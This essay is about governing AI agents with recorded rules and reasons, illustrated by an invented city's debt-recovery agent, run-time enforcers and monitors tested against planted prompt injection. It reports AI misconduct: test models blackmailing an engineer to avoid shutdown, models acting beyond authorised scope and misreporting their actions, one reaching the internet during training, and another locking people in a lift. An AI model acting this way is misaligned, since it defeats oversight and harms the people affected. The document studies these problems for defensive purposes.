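The closest thing to records of intent in wide use is the instruction file that programmers write for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent reads at the start of each session. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found these files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active software projects. About 83% of the projects with such files gave a reason for at least one directive, but 74% of directives had none, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence. Language models did most of the classification, and their labels matched a human reviewer's less closely than they matched one another's, at least for the topics of statements. Many directives, such as which command to run, hardly need a reason. But when a rule needs a reason and has none, anyone who later wants to change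 it will have little information to guide them.

Rules without reasons are hard to retire. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) studied a personal collection of documents and scripts that three AI tools edited every day for six weeks. It replayed five past mistakes with and without the fix that had followed each one. The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the mistake did not occur even without the fix. The sample is small, with three runs per case, but the results suggest that a rule can remain long after anyone needs it. The paper also cites a study of 1,867 software projects in which instruction files grew by 226% on average over their lifetime, while older instructions became less likely to disappear. An expiry date forces somebody to review a rule, and a recorded reason gives them something to test. The collection's rules also sensibly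 allowed agents to add entries to logs but required their owner's explicit approval to change a rule.

Factual claims need different treatment from rules. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders were, and estimated that only 2.2% were real errors. They also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program could use which others. These rules often described the program a team wanted instead of the one it had. Of the 184, 33 were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken.

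An agent that can't tell descriptions from rules may obey an outdated description as if it were an order. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests in which agents followed outdated instruction files over the code even though they recognised the conflict. The paper recommends that developers train models to check descriptions of code against the code itself, but still follow rules such as running tests before saving a change. In the city, a recent payslip can disprove the description "payroll records show the tenant's current income", but it can't change the rule that limits deductions.

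Agents also write some of these records. Zarzycki found signs of a generator, a tool, text shared with other projects or AI authorship in about a third of instruction sets. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes a fault called "init fossilization", in which a tool generates the file when a project starts and nobody reviews it afterwards. Human reviewers can leave gaps too. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites a study of 717 code changes proposed by agents, in which a third of the rejected changes had no visible reason for the decision. The author field in a record therefore has to name the person who adopted the text, regardless of who or what drafted it.

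### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

AI developers publish much longer documents about how they want their general-purpose models to behave. These don't authorise a particular task, but they are useful examples because they combine rules with reasons.

Anthropic uses a constitution in training its Claude models and published the current version in January 2026. It replaced a version from May 2023, partly because Claude had struggled to apply the older guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune in January 2026 that models need to understand "why we want them to behave in certain ways". Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the new document is 84 pages long and is written mainly for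 Claude to read.

OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec should let staff, users and policymakers debate what the models ought to do, and help them tell whether a surprising behaviour is a fault or intended. The Spec opens with OpenAI's goals and how it balances them, then separates hard rules from defaults that users or developers can override. For harder cases, it lists considerations and gives short examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. OpenAI wants the goals to help settle ambiguities in the rules, but doesn't want its models to pursue them on their own initiative. The city could use its reasons in the same way. "Recover public money" would explain the agent's task without authorising it to look for public money elsewhere.

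| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Names the lead authors and credits several Claude models | Dozens of staff wrote text, and a group from across the company approves changes |
| Reasons | Explains the thinking behind the values it sets out | Gives goals at the start, with considerations and examples for hard cases; a separate post explains the structure |
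| Revisions | A dated edition that Anthropic expects to revise | Dated notes on each update, with a public source file and list of changes |

Anthropic is more specific about authorship. It names Askell as the primary author, who wrote most of the text, and Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of many sections. It also credits Claude models, which could conflict with Haryanto's rule that an agent can't write its own mandate, although helping with a draft is different from having the authority to adopt it.

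OpenAI gives more detail about revisions. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists updates in September, October and December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The September note connects new rules about acting within an agreed scope to the release of an agent. In August OpenAI removed outdated guidance for models that predate its reasoning models. It had explained in March that some rules only compensated for weaknesses in earlier models, such as a rule to show their work before answering a difficult calculation. Recording such a reason makes it easier to see when a rule is no longer needed.

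A record that governs an agent should give the date each rule takes effect as well as the date the record was signed or published, because the two can differ. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, so if a model departs from it, the cause may be a fault or a change that OpenAI hasn't made yet. Anthropic trained Claude on its document before publishing it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the text in late 2025, after which Askell confirmed that it was part of the training.

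Both companies revise their documents, so readers also need to know who can change them. Anybody at OpenAI can propose a change, and the company also collects comments from the public. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic commit to consulting at least Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and say publicly if it overrides either. Readers of a city's document likewise need to know whether the official who benefits from a looser limit can loosen it alone.

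### A record for the benefits agent

The invented city's record could read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Aim | Recover housing benefit that the city paid in error. |
| Protected interest | Tenants who repay can still pay their rent and keep their homes. |
| Hard limits | 1. Deductions may not exceed 10% of the tenant's monthly income after tax. 2. No deduction may start while the tenant has an appeal open. |
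| Guidance for borderline cases | If a deduction within the 10% limit would probably put the tenant behind with the rent, take less. If the available information doesn't settle this, pass the case to Peter Hall, senior benefits officer. |
| Reasons | The city wants to recover public money without causing rent arrears. Arrears can lead to eviction, which leaves a family without its home and costs the city more than the debt. A tenant who wins an appeal should not have gone without the money in the meantime. |
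| Rejected options | A flat £50 a month is easy to check but takes too much from the poorest tenants. A 20% limit recovers money faster but carries a greater risk of arrears. |
| Factual assumptions | Payroll and tax records show the tenant's current income. Most tenants can lose 10% of their income without missing rent. An eviction costs the city more than the average debt. Staff register each appeal on the day it arrives. The audit team checks these assumptions every three months. |
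| Author and authority | Margaret Doyle, head of the benefits office, under powers that the council gave to her post. The supplier drafted the guidance; she revised and adopted it. |
| Dates | Signed on 11 January 2027. In force from 18 January 2027. Expires on 30 June 2027, after which the agent starts no new deductions unless the council renews the record. |
| Who may amend | The head of the benefits office may tighten a limit or revise the guidance. Only the council may loosen a limit or change the aim or the protected interest. The agent and the supplier may propose amendments but not make them. Each amendment carries a name, a date and a reason, and the city keeps every earlier version. |

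The 10% limit is an imperfect stand-in for the protected interest. A tenant who takes home £1,500 a month might have £100 left after rent and essential bills. The limit would allow a £150 deduction, leaving her £50 short. An auditor with only the hard limits would find nothing wrong with this deduction. Under the guidance, the agent should take no more than £100, and if it doesn't know her bills it should pass the case to Peter Hall.

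If the agent lacked enough information in a quarter of its 4,000 monthly cases, that caution would send Hall 1,000 cases a month. At six minutes each, they would take him 100 hours. The city could ask tenants for more information or accept a cruder test of hardship, but it should record which it chose and why.

The auditors can use the assumptions to decide what to look for. If tenants with deductions miss rent noticeably more often than similar tenants without them, the 10% limit is probably too high, and Doyle can lower it on her own signature. She can also add protection for heating costs in March, because this tightens a limit. If a colleague wants 20% before the financial year ends, Doyle has to ask the council, whose members will find 20% among the rejected options, with the reason it was rejected.

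## How can a recorded intent govern what a system does?

When Margaret Doyle lowers the limit on deductions in the record, the agent will take less from tenants only if something connects the record to its actions. One way is to have software compare each action the agent proposes with the record and stop those that don't comply. Another is to train the model on the aims and the reasons behind them, so that it seldom proposes such actions. Haryanto argues that training gives a model tendencies, whereas a check can show that somebody authorised a particular action.

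### The intent-governed loop

Haryanto's design for such a check is the "intent-governed loop". Nobody has implemented it yet, so what follows is how it should work.

The Planner is the language model that does the agent's reasoning. It selects the mandate it will act under, proposes one action and attaches a justification. In the justification, it names the facts it relied on, cites the official records that hold them and claims that the action respects the limits. The Planner can propose only high-level actions from a fixed list, such as "start a deduction", and can't write directly to the city's payment system. It keeps no memory between proposals. Haryanto wants an auditor to be able to give it the same material later and get the same proposal. This is optimistic, since language models can answer differently when given identical material.

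The Enforcer then checks the proposal in two stages. Ordinary code tests the hard limits against current records. If the proposal passes, a second language model compares it with the written guidance and the interest that the record protects, and checks whether the action would do harm despite satisfying the limits. The Enforcer can allow the action, deny it or escalate it to a named person. The second model can make the result stricter, but it can't allow an action that the code has denied or escalated. If both stages allow the action, the Enforcer itself makes the change in the city's systems.

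Haryanto's text lets the second model deny an action outright, but the pseudocode sends every objection that model raises to the named person. Under the pseudocode, that person would receive all the doubtful cases as well as those outside the mandate.

The system stores mandates, evidence, proposals and decisions as timestamped entries in what Haryanto calls a temporal governance graph. Links between entries let software find every action that depends on a particular fact. When the fact changes, the software marks those actions as stale, and the agent can't carry them out without a new check. Each entry also has a cryptographic hash, which stops matching if somebody alters the entry.

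Four conditions, or invariants, must hold throughout:

- **No orphan action:** every action belongs to a mandate in force, falls within its scope and has passed both stages of the check.
- **No stale execution:** the evidence for an action is still current when the action takes effect.
- **Mandatory escalation:** if a case needs a human decision, the agent stops and sends the full justification to the person named in the mandate.
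- **No silent override:** the agent can't bypass the Enforcer, and every action it takes has an entry in the graph.

### Four cases for the benefits agent

Suppose a tenant takes home £1,500 a month, has £300 left after rent and essential bills, and owes the city £900. On Monday the agent proposes to deduct £120 a month. It cites the payroll record, the bills she declared and the appeals register, which has no entry for her. The code confirms that £120 is below 10% of her take-home pay, which is £150, and that she has no open appeal. The second model then checks whether the deduction would put her behind with the rent. She would still have £180 to spare, so it allows the deduction.

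If the agent had proposed £200, the code would have denied it without passing the proposal to the second model, so even a persuasive argument that this tenant could afford the money would have made no difference. The agent could still have proposed a smaller sum.

Another tenant has died owing £900, and the agent proposes to recover the money from the estate. This fits the aim of recovering public money, but an estate has no monthly income, so the code cannot apply the 10% limit. Denying the claim could be wrong, since the city may have a right to the money. Allowing it would leave software to decide whether to pursue a bereaved family, a question no one at the city has considered. The agent stops and sends the proposal to Peter Hall, the officer named in the record for unclear cases. The code can trigger this referral only if a programmer has put the scope into exact form, for example by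 requiring that the claimant be alive.

On Wednesday, before the £120 deduction takes effect, the first tenant's payroll record changes. She has lost some shifts and now takes home £1,100. Monday's approval lapses, and the agent has to propose a deduction again. The limit is now £110, so the code would deny £120. Any change in the evidence requires a new check, so the approval would also have lapsed if her pay had risen.

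This protection applies only until an action takes effect. If one approval had set up a year of deductions, a fall in income in the third month would come too late to stop them. The city would do better to have the agent propose each month's deduction separately.

### What the loop leaves to people

The claim on the estate can't go ahead until Hall decides, so he has a veto in that case. The loop therefore returns the cases that the record leaves open to a person. In all other cases, software blocks actions on terms that people set in advance, and no one needs to be present.

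Hall's veto is useful only if he has time to think. To guard against approval fatigue, Haryanto proposes measuring how many cases the system escalates and how many of those escalations were unnecessary. Another proposed measure is the share of escalated cases that reached the right person with a full justification. A city could score perfectly on that measure even if Hall approved every case without reading it.

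The checks also depend on the city's records. If the payroll data are wrong, both stages can work as designed and still allow a harmful deduction. A fact may also change in the short time between the check and the action. Haryanto notes that the system could rule this out only by reading the facts, checking the proposal and carrying it out as one indivisible step.

Mandates can also conflict. The debt team's mandate might require an agent to start recovering money from a family whom the homelessness team's mandate protects from new deductions. Haryanto proposes that the city set an order of precedence in advance and, where that doesn't settle the matter, send the case to a named person with both mandates attached. Haryanto acknowledges that a technical order of precedence may not match how authority actually works in an organisation.

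### Tests of run-time checks

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a working prototype of parts of such a design. Its "behavioural envelope" is a file that sets out which tools and data each agent may use, when a person must approve an action and how much the agents may spend. Software between the agents and their tools applies these rules. The agents can ask for changes within the envelope, but widening it requires separate authorisation.

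In their design, the software can also "sanitise" an action, changing it so that it complies. In the city, it could cut a proposed deduction of £200 to £150, the most the hard limit allows, whether or not the tenant can afford that. Denying the proposal at least makes the agent look at her circumstances again.

Luo and Leon-Garcia ran three example applications 50 times each, deliberately introducing faults in half of the runs. A script approved every request for human review so that the runs could finish unattended. The runs therefore show that the software can pause an action and log the decision, but not how well people would decide. Luo and Leon-Garcia consider exact code suitable for permissions and spending limits. They describe checks by learned models as probabilistic enforcement that can't give absolute assurance, and this would apply to Haryanto's second model too. They also note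 that the software can enforce the whole policy only if every relevant action passes through it. If the city's agent could write to tenants through a separate email system, a check on deductions wouldn't stop it from sending threats.

Copty and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, measured how well models make this kind of judgement. They used their Intent Profile, the five-part summary of an agent's purpose and limits, in four ways:

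- A model classifies each request before the agent acts.
- A model reviews the whole run after the agent has finished.
- A model rewrites or blocks incoming text before the agent reads it.
- The profile's limits go into the agent's own instructions.

The profile helped most with innocent requests that fell outside an agent's job, such as a tenant asking the debt agent to arrange a parking permit. The classifier's F1 score for these requests rose from 8% with the original policies and configuration to 76% with the profile. Without the profile, the classifier had mistaken many of them for legitimate work. If a city wants its agent to escalate cases outside its remit, the agent must first be able to recognise them.

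Copty and colleagues tested review after the event on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that contain text planted to divert the agent. They recorded more than 10,000 runs, and the state of the simulation showed whether the agent had been diverted. Each monitor scored every run for how suspicious it looked. The main measure was the probability that a successful attack scored higher than another run, where 50% would be chance. This probability was 94.9% with the profile, 89.7% with the agent's original configuration and 90.9% for AlignmentCheck, which checks a run against the user's request.

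The profile did less well on false alarms. At an alarm threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor with the profile caught 93.3% of successful attacks, compared with 91.2% for AlignmentCheck. But about 24% of its alarms were false, compared with 4% for AlignmentCheck. That 24% works out to a false alarm in roughly 9% of the runs where no attack succeeded.

That rate would be a burden if violations were rare. Suppose the city's agent exceeded its mandate in 40 of its 4,000 monthly cases and the monitor performed as it did in the test. The monitor would catch about 37 of the 40 and raise about 360 false alarms, which would take staff 36 hours to clear at six minutes each. The city could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more violations. Ordinary cases might cause fewer false alarms than the test runs did, because only 97 of those runs involved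 no attack. The monitors ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may do better.

For the remaining two protections, one model simulated the agent's answer and another judged whether the agent had met or refused the request. A legitimate request counted as a success only if the agent met it in full, and any other request only if the agent refused it completely. The comparison included DataFilter, an existing tool that removes planted instructions from text.

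| Protection | Legitimate requests met | Requests outside the job refused | Deliberate misuse refused | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 49% | 85% | 44% |
| DataFilter | 90% | 67% | 90% | 66% |
| Rewriting text with the profile | 91% | 85% | 96% | 66% |
| Profile in the instructions | 94% | 77% | 96% | 64% |

Using the profile to rewrite text lowered the share of legitimate requests the agent completed by six percentage points, and using it to change the instructions lowered that share by three. If the city's cases followed the same pattern, the agent would fail to complete 240 more legitimate cases a month with the first use, or 120 more with the second. Some of these might be from tenants asking it to correct a deduction, who would go without money until a person looked at the case. Under either protection, the agent still failed to refuse about a third of attacks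 completely. All of these figures come from invented agents and simulated answers, so they are better evidence that the profile helps than of the error rate a city should expect.

### Training on reasons

A run-time check can only stop or alter what an agent proposes. Luo and Leon-Garcia observe that an application whose agents keep attempting forbidden actions would be inefficient and hard to operate, even if the software blocked every attempt. Developers therefore also try to train models to make fewer bad proposals.

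The main evidence that reasons help comes from Anthropic. The company had found that in fictional test scenarios, models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted mostly of conversations, and that what the model learned from them didn't carry over reliably to situations where it could use tools.

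The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests. The average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions, so that the assistant more often explained the ethical reasons for its choice. Training on the best set of these reduced the rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't seem to explain the difference.

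Both sets of examples showed good behaviour and neither was a list of rules, so comparing them doesn't quite test rules alone against rules with reasons. The instructions behind the best set also encouraged attitudes such as openness about uncertainty and respect for human decisions. Some of the improvement may have come from those attitudes rather than from the explanations.

The low rate is also weak evidence of how the model would behave in new situations, because the training examples resembled the tests. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples of this type, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

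To find training that would carry over, Kutasov and colleagues used a new set of conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant only gave careful advice. Training on this set improved the model about as much as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

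The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and having an assistant discuss a dilemma was evidently not enough. In the last step of preparing each conversation, a model rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution. Without this step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%, close to the original 22%.

In other experiments, researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behaved well, with the characters' reasons included. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was written to match the tests. A fall of that size in unfamiliar situations suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.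 Still, a 19% blackmail rate is far too high for a system that acts without supervision.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, couldn't fully explain why some methods worked, and couldn't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they hadn't tested. The reasons in their training examples were explanations addressed to the user, with the model's private reasoning switched off. Training on these explanations changed behaviour, but that doesn't establish that a model acts for the reasons it gives. Anthropic's later case studies reported concerning behaviour in other simulated settings, including agents that altered records.

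The models in these experiments also learned broad principles, but a city needs its agent to follow particular reasons about rent and debt. The results on advice suggest that a supplier could try to teach these reasons by training the model on conversations in which a benefits officer asks whether to take money from a tenant who is close to arrears, and the assistant explains its answer using the council's reasons. Whether this would carry over to the agent's own decisions about deductions is untested.

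Training is also a slow way to apply an amendment. When Doyle decides in March to protect money for heating, a programmer can change the limit in the Enforcer that week and staff can add the new wording to the agent's instructions, without the supplier having to train another model. Training seems better suited to making a model good at applying reasons in general, while the city supplies the current limits and reasons at run time.

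### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A model can also get worse at staying within its authority as it gets better at its work. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and Rai reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

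Part of the difficulty was a trade-off with persistence. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it could also continue without asking permission, or use outside tools when that was unsafe. Similarly, if a developer rewards a debt-recovery agent for closing cases, the agent may learn to get around anything that slows it down, including the city's limit on deductions.

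Weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next version did not keep this improvement, and OpenAI planned to investigate why. On 9 September, it had also added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

The decision shows that a leading developer, despite a strong incentive to release its product, judged that its training had not made the model dependable enough in this respect. The case doesn't test whether training on reasons works, because the press reports give no failure rates and don't compare training methods.

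Outside barriers can fail too. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot during training. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The city's agent would handle about 14 cases in two and a half hours if it worked around the clock.

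OpenAI combines training with outside controls. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had trained the model to respect safety restrictions more reliably and had added monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorised activity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said followed users' directions more closely when producing slides, documents and spreadsheets. Following such directions is a different skill from stopping when a task requires authority that the user hasn't given.

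The city should keep its hard limits in code for the same reason, and should retest its agent whenever the supplier installs a new model. Staff could rerun the £120 deduction, the £200 deduction, the dead tenant's estate and the changed payroll record with the Enforcer switched off, in a copy of the system that can't affect real payments. If the new model proposes the £200 deduction more often than the old one did, the city is relying more heavily on the code, even though the record hasn't changed.

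## What happens in a case the record did not foresee?

A household in the invented city takes home £1,500 a month, pays £1,400 in rent and owes the council £900. Someone who read only the rule would take the £150 a month that the 10% limit allows, causing the arrears that the limit was meant to prevent. If they had also read the reason for the limit, they would take less than £100, because the household also has to eat. Margaret Doyle's guidance already covers this case, but she can't have foreseen everything, if only because nobody can list every relevant reason in advance.

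Another tenant, who earns £600 a month and also owes £900, has just inherited £5,000. The guidance doesn't cover her case. The limit keeps her deductions to £60 a month, so the city would wait 15 months for money she could repay at once without risking her home. The rule therefore allows the city to take £150 from the household, which defeats the rule's purpose, and forbids it to take £900 from this tenant, which would not.

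An agent that followed the reason in both cases would depart from the rule by taking less from the household and more from the tenant. Taking more is riskier. If the agent takes too little, the city gets its money late, but if it takes too much, perhaps because the tenant has already promised her inheritance to somebody else, it has broken a limit that people set so that no argument could override it. Haryanto's design accounts for this difference by letting the model that reads the guidance make a decision stricter but never looser. The agent can still write to the tenant and invite her to repay early.

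### Mission command

Armies have long had to cope with orders that stop fitting the situation. Under mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice, a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the result to achieve, then lets them decide how to achieve it. US Army doctrine calls this statement the commander's intent. For example, a captain might order a platoon to hold a bridge so that the enemy can't cross the river before dark. If the radio fails and the enemy starts to cross at a ford two miles upstream, a lieutenant who knows the purpose of the order will move to the ford rather than stay at the bridge, as the order alone would require.

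The case for this way of commanding is that people on the spot know things the commander doesn't, and that waiting for permission often does more harm than an occasional bad decision. A city that can't review 4,000 cases a month has a similar reason to state its purposes.

But besides a well-written intent, US Army doctrine requires competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. The lieutenant has trained with the captain, may change the method but not the purpose, and will have to explain the move afterwards. Baum and colleagues pointed out that training and conversation don't dependably give an agent the same understanding. The agent also has less need to act alone than the lieutenant, who can't reach the captain and faces an enemy that won't wait. The agent can send a case to Peter Hall, the senior benefits officer, and a deduction can usually wait a few days.

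### Three ways to read a law

Judges often have to apply a text written by people they have never met. In a standard example, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and it is unclear whether the ban covers an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor.

Textualists start from what the words would mean to an ordinary reader. Their best argument is that legislators voted for the words, often after a compromise, and a judge who appeals to the law's purpose may give one side what it failed to win. People can also find out beforehand what a text requires of them. A tenant can check a 10% limit against her payslip, but she can't check an agent's opinion of what would keep her in her home. *Speaking of Language* (2026) notes that scholars dispute whether the principles textualists use are as neutral as they appear.

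Purposivists treat a law's words as a means to an end. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the law on wills made no exception for murderers. Purposivists argue that legislators write with certain cases in mind, so a judge does not defer to them by applying their words in a case where doing so defeats the law's purpose. By the same argument, Doyle would not consider an agent obedient if it took £150 from the household.

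Originalists, many of whom are also textualists, hold that a text keeps the meaning it had when people adopted it. They argue that if the meaning could shift with each generation of readers, judges could change the law without a vote. Suppose the government starts paying a monthly energy credit through wages in April 2027. If the credit counts as "income after tax", the agent may take 10% of it. An originalist would ask what readers understood by those words in January, when Doyle signed the record. Since the credit didn't exist then, the originalist would have to infer the answer from how people classified similar payments.

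A record with reasons removes part of this dispute. Judges often have to reconstruct a purpose from debates and drafts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that the process for writing AI constitutions leaves no comparable record of deliberation to help interpreters. Doyle, however, adopted her reasons in the same document as her limits, which gives textualists who object to guessing at purposes less reason to object. They would still resist using a general purpose to override a specific limit, so the record should state which prevails.

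### How language models read rules

Models can respond to a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this with stories such as one about a restaurant that bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb customers. A blind man's quiet guide dog breaks the wording but not the purpose, while a badly behaved monkey defeats the purpose without breaking the wording. They gave such stories to 115 people and four models, including new versions written after the models' training data ended. Both wording and purpose affected the judgements of the people and of every model. In a later test with four newer models, the models' average ratings had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

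Averages can hide large differences between models, however. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the models to reflect before answering. When somebody had broken only a rule's wording, Claude 3 Opus judged 98% of the time that they had broken the rule, compared with 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When somebody had defeated only the rule's purpose, the figures were 24% and 49%. These are 2024 models, but the comparison suggests that a city could change how its agent reads a limit just by changing supplier. More reasoning doesn't necessarily make models agree. Nunes and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of five newer models and found no clear effect on most, though Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wording less weight when it reasoned more.

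Models look much more rigid in other experiments. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions. People balanced law and justice, but models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were slightly more influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the model disregarded it, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

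The two sets of results are compatible because a rule's purpose is part of understanding the rule, while justice and sympathy may be reasons to depart from it. They suggest that the city's agent is more likely to respond to the risk of arrears if the record gives that risk as the reason for the limit. An agent told only to "follow the limits" could ignore hardship that the limits don't mention, and one told to "treat tenants fairly" could ignore the limits.

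A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes. In one example, based on a real case, a contractor installs a trampoline in a garden, a child is later injured on it, and the models are asked whether insurance for "landscaping" covers the contractor. The researchers worded the question about each dispute in nine ways, for instance by putting "no" before "yes" or asking whether the contractor was *not* covered. Slight changes like these sometimes led to very different conclusions, and the models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's. Fourteen of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

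An AI model can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 hard questions from real cases and found that leading models of the time sometimes gave different answers about who should win when asked the same question again, even on settings that made their answers as predictable as possible. Two tenants with identical finances could therefore get different deductions from the same agent on the same day.

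Models also disagree about how to interpret documents that developers wrote for them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that forced models to trade one value against another, such as a demand for a confident sales pitch with no caveats. They then gave three models OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked whether answers to these requests complied with it. Any two of the three agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. The requests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary ones would probably produce less disagreement.

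He and colleagues found similar splits over 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. Five models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Many of these rules are much vaguer than a 10% limit. One requires an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

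### Making readings agree

He and colleagues measured disagreement by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of readers who give a particular answer, summed over all answers. With base-2 logarithms, H is 0 if five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. They then told every model to use the same method of interpretation, such as a narrow reading that resembles textualism or a broad one that resembles purposivism. On the five most disputed rules, giving no method produced the most disagreement or close to it, though some methods worked better than others on particular rules.

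They also propose rewriting a rule until readers who use different methods reach the same answer. In the city, one reader who looks only at the wording and another who looks at the purpose would disagree about taking £150 from the household. They would agree if the limit were "10% of income, or whatever remains after rent, whichever is lower". This version still allows a deduction of £100, which leaves nothing for food, because each rewrite deals only with a case that somebody has noticed.

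The method the record names may be the wrong one, since models that all read the 10% limit narrowly will all agree to take £150. Broad readings, which the five models leaned towards by default, have their own dangers. He et al. describe asking GPT-4 to act as the operator of a lift during an epidemic, under Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not let a human come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby despite a lockdown, the model shut them in the lift to keep them safe. An agent equally eager to protect tenants' homes might withhold money from them to pay their rent. The record should therefore let the agent cite the protected interest as a reason to take less, but not to claim new powers.

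Models can also agree on one reading of a rule when another is reasonable. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Where the grading rules didn't cover how to judge the quality of reasoning, one examiner read them differently from the other two, and both readings were coherent. Twenty-two of the models came close to the majority's reading. One dissenter among three people is weak evidence about examiners in general, but a city that consulted several models and found them unanimous could easily miss a reading that its own staff would defend. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that a judge who asks a chatbot what a word means is assuming that there is one correct answer.

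Disagreement between models, however, can show people where a text needs work. Zhang and colleagues looked at the requests on which OpenAI's own models differed most. All five models broke the Model Spec, according to a majority of the judges, in 9.7% of these requests and in 0.7% of those on which the models differed least. The researchers found principles that contradicted each other when they examined such cases. Before adopting a record, the city could put a few hundred invented cases to several models and have Doyle settle those on which the models disagree. The city shouldn't settle them by choosing whichever model writes the best justification. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) warns that models can produce persuasive legal argument without doing the reasoning that makes a judge's ruling legitimate.

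### When reasons don't settle the matter

Even a perfect reader may find that the reasons in a record don't lead to a single answer. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, builds on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that reasons often make several options acceptable without making any of them best. Raz's example is someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they don't seem exactly equal in value either, because then a small rise in lawyers' pay would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. More information or computing power doesn't help in such cases, because the difficulty doesn't come from a missing fact.

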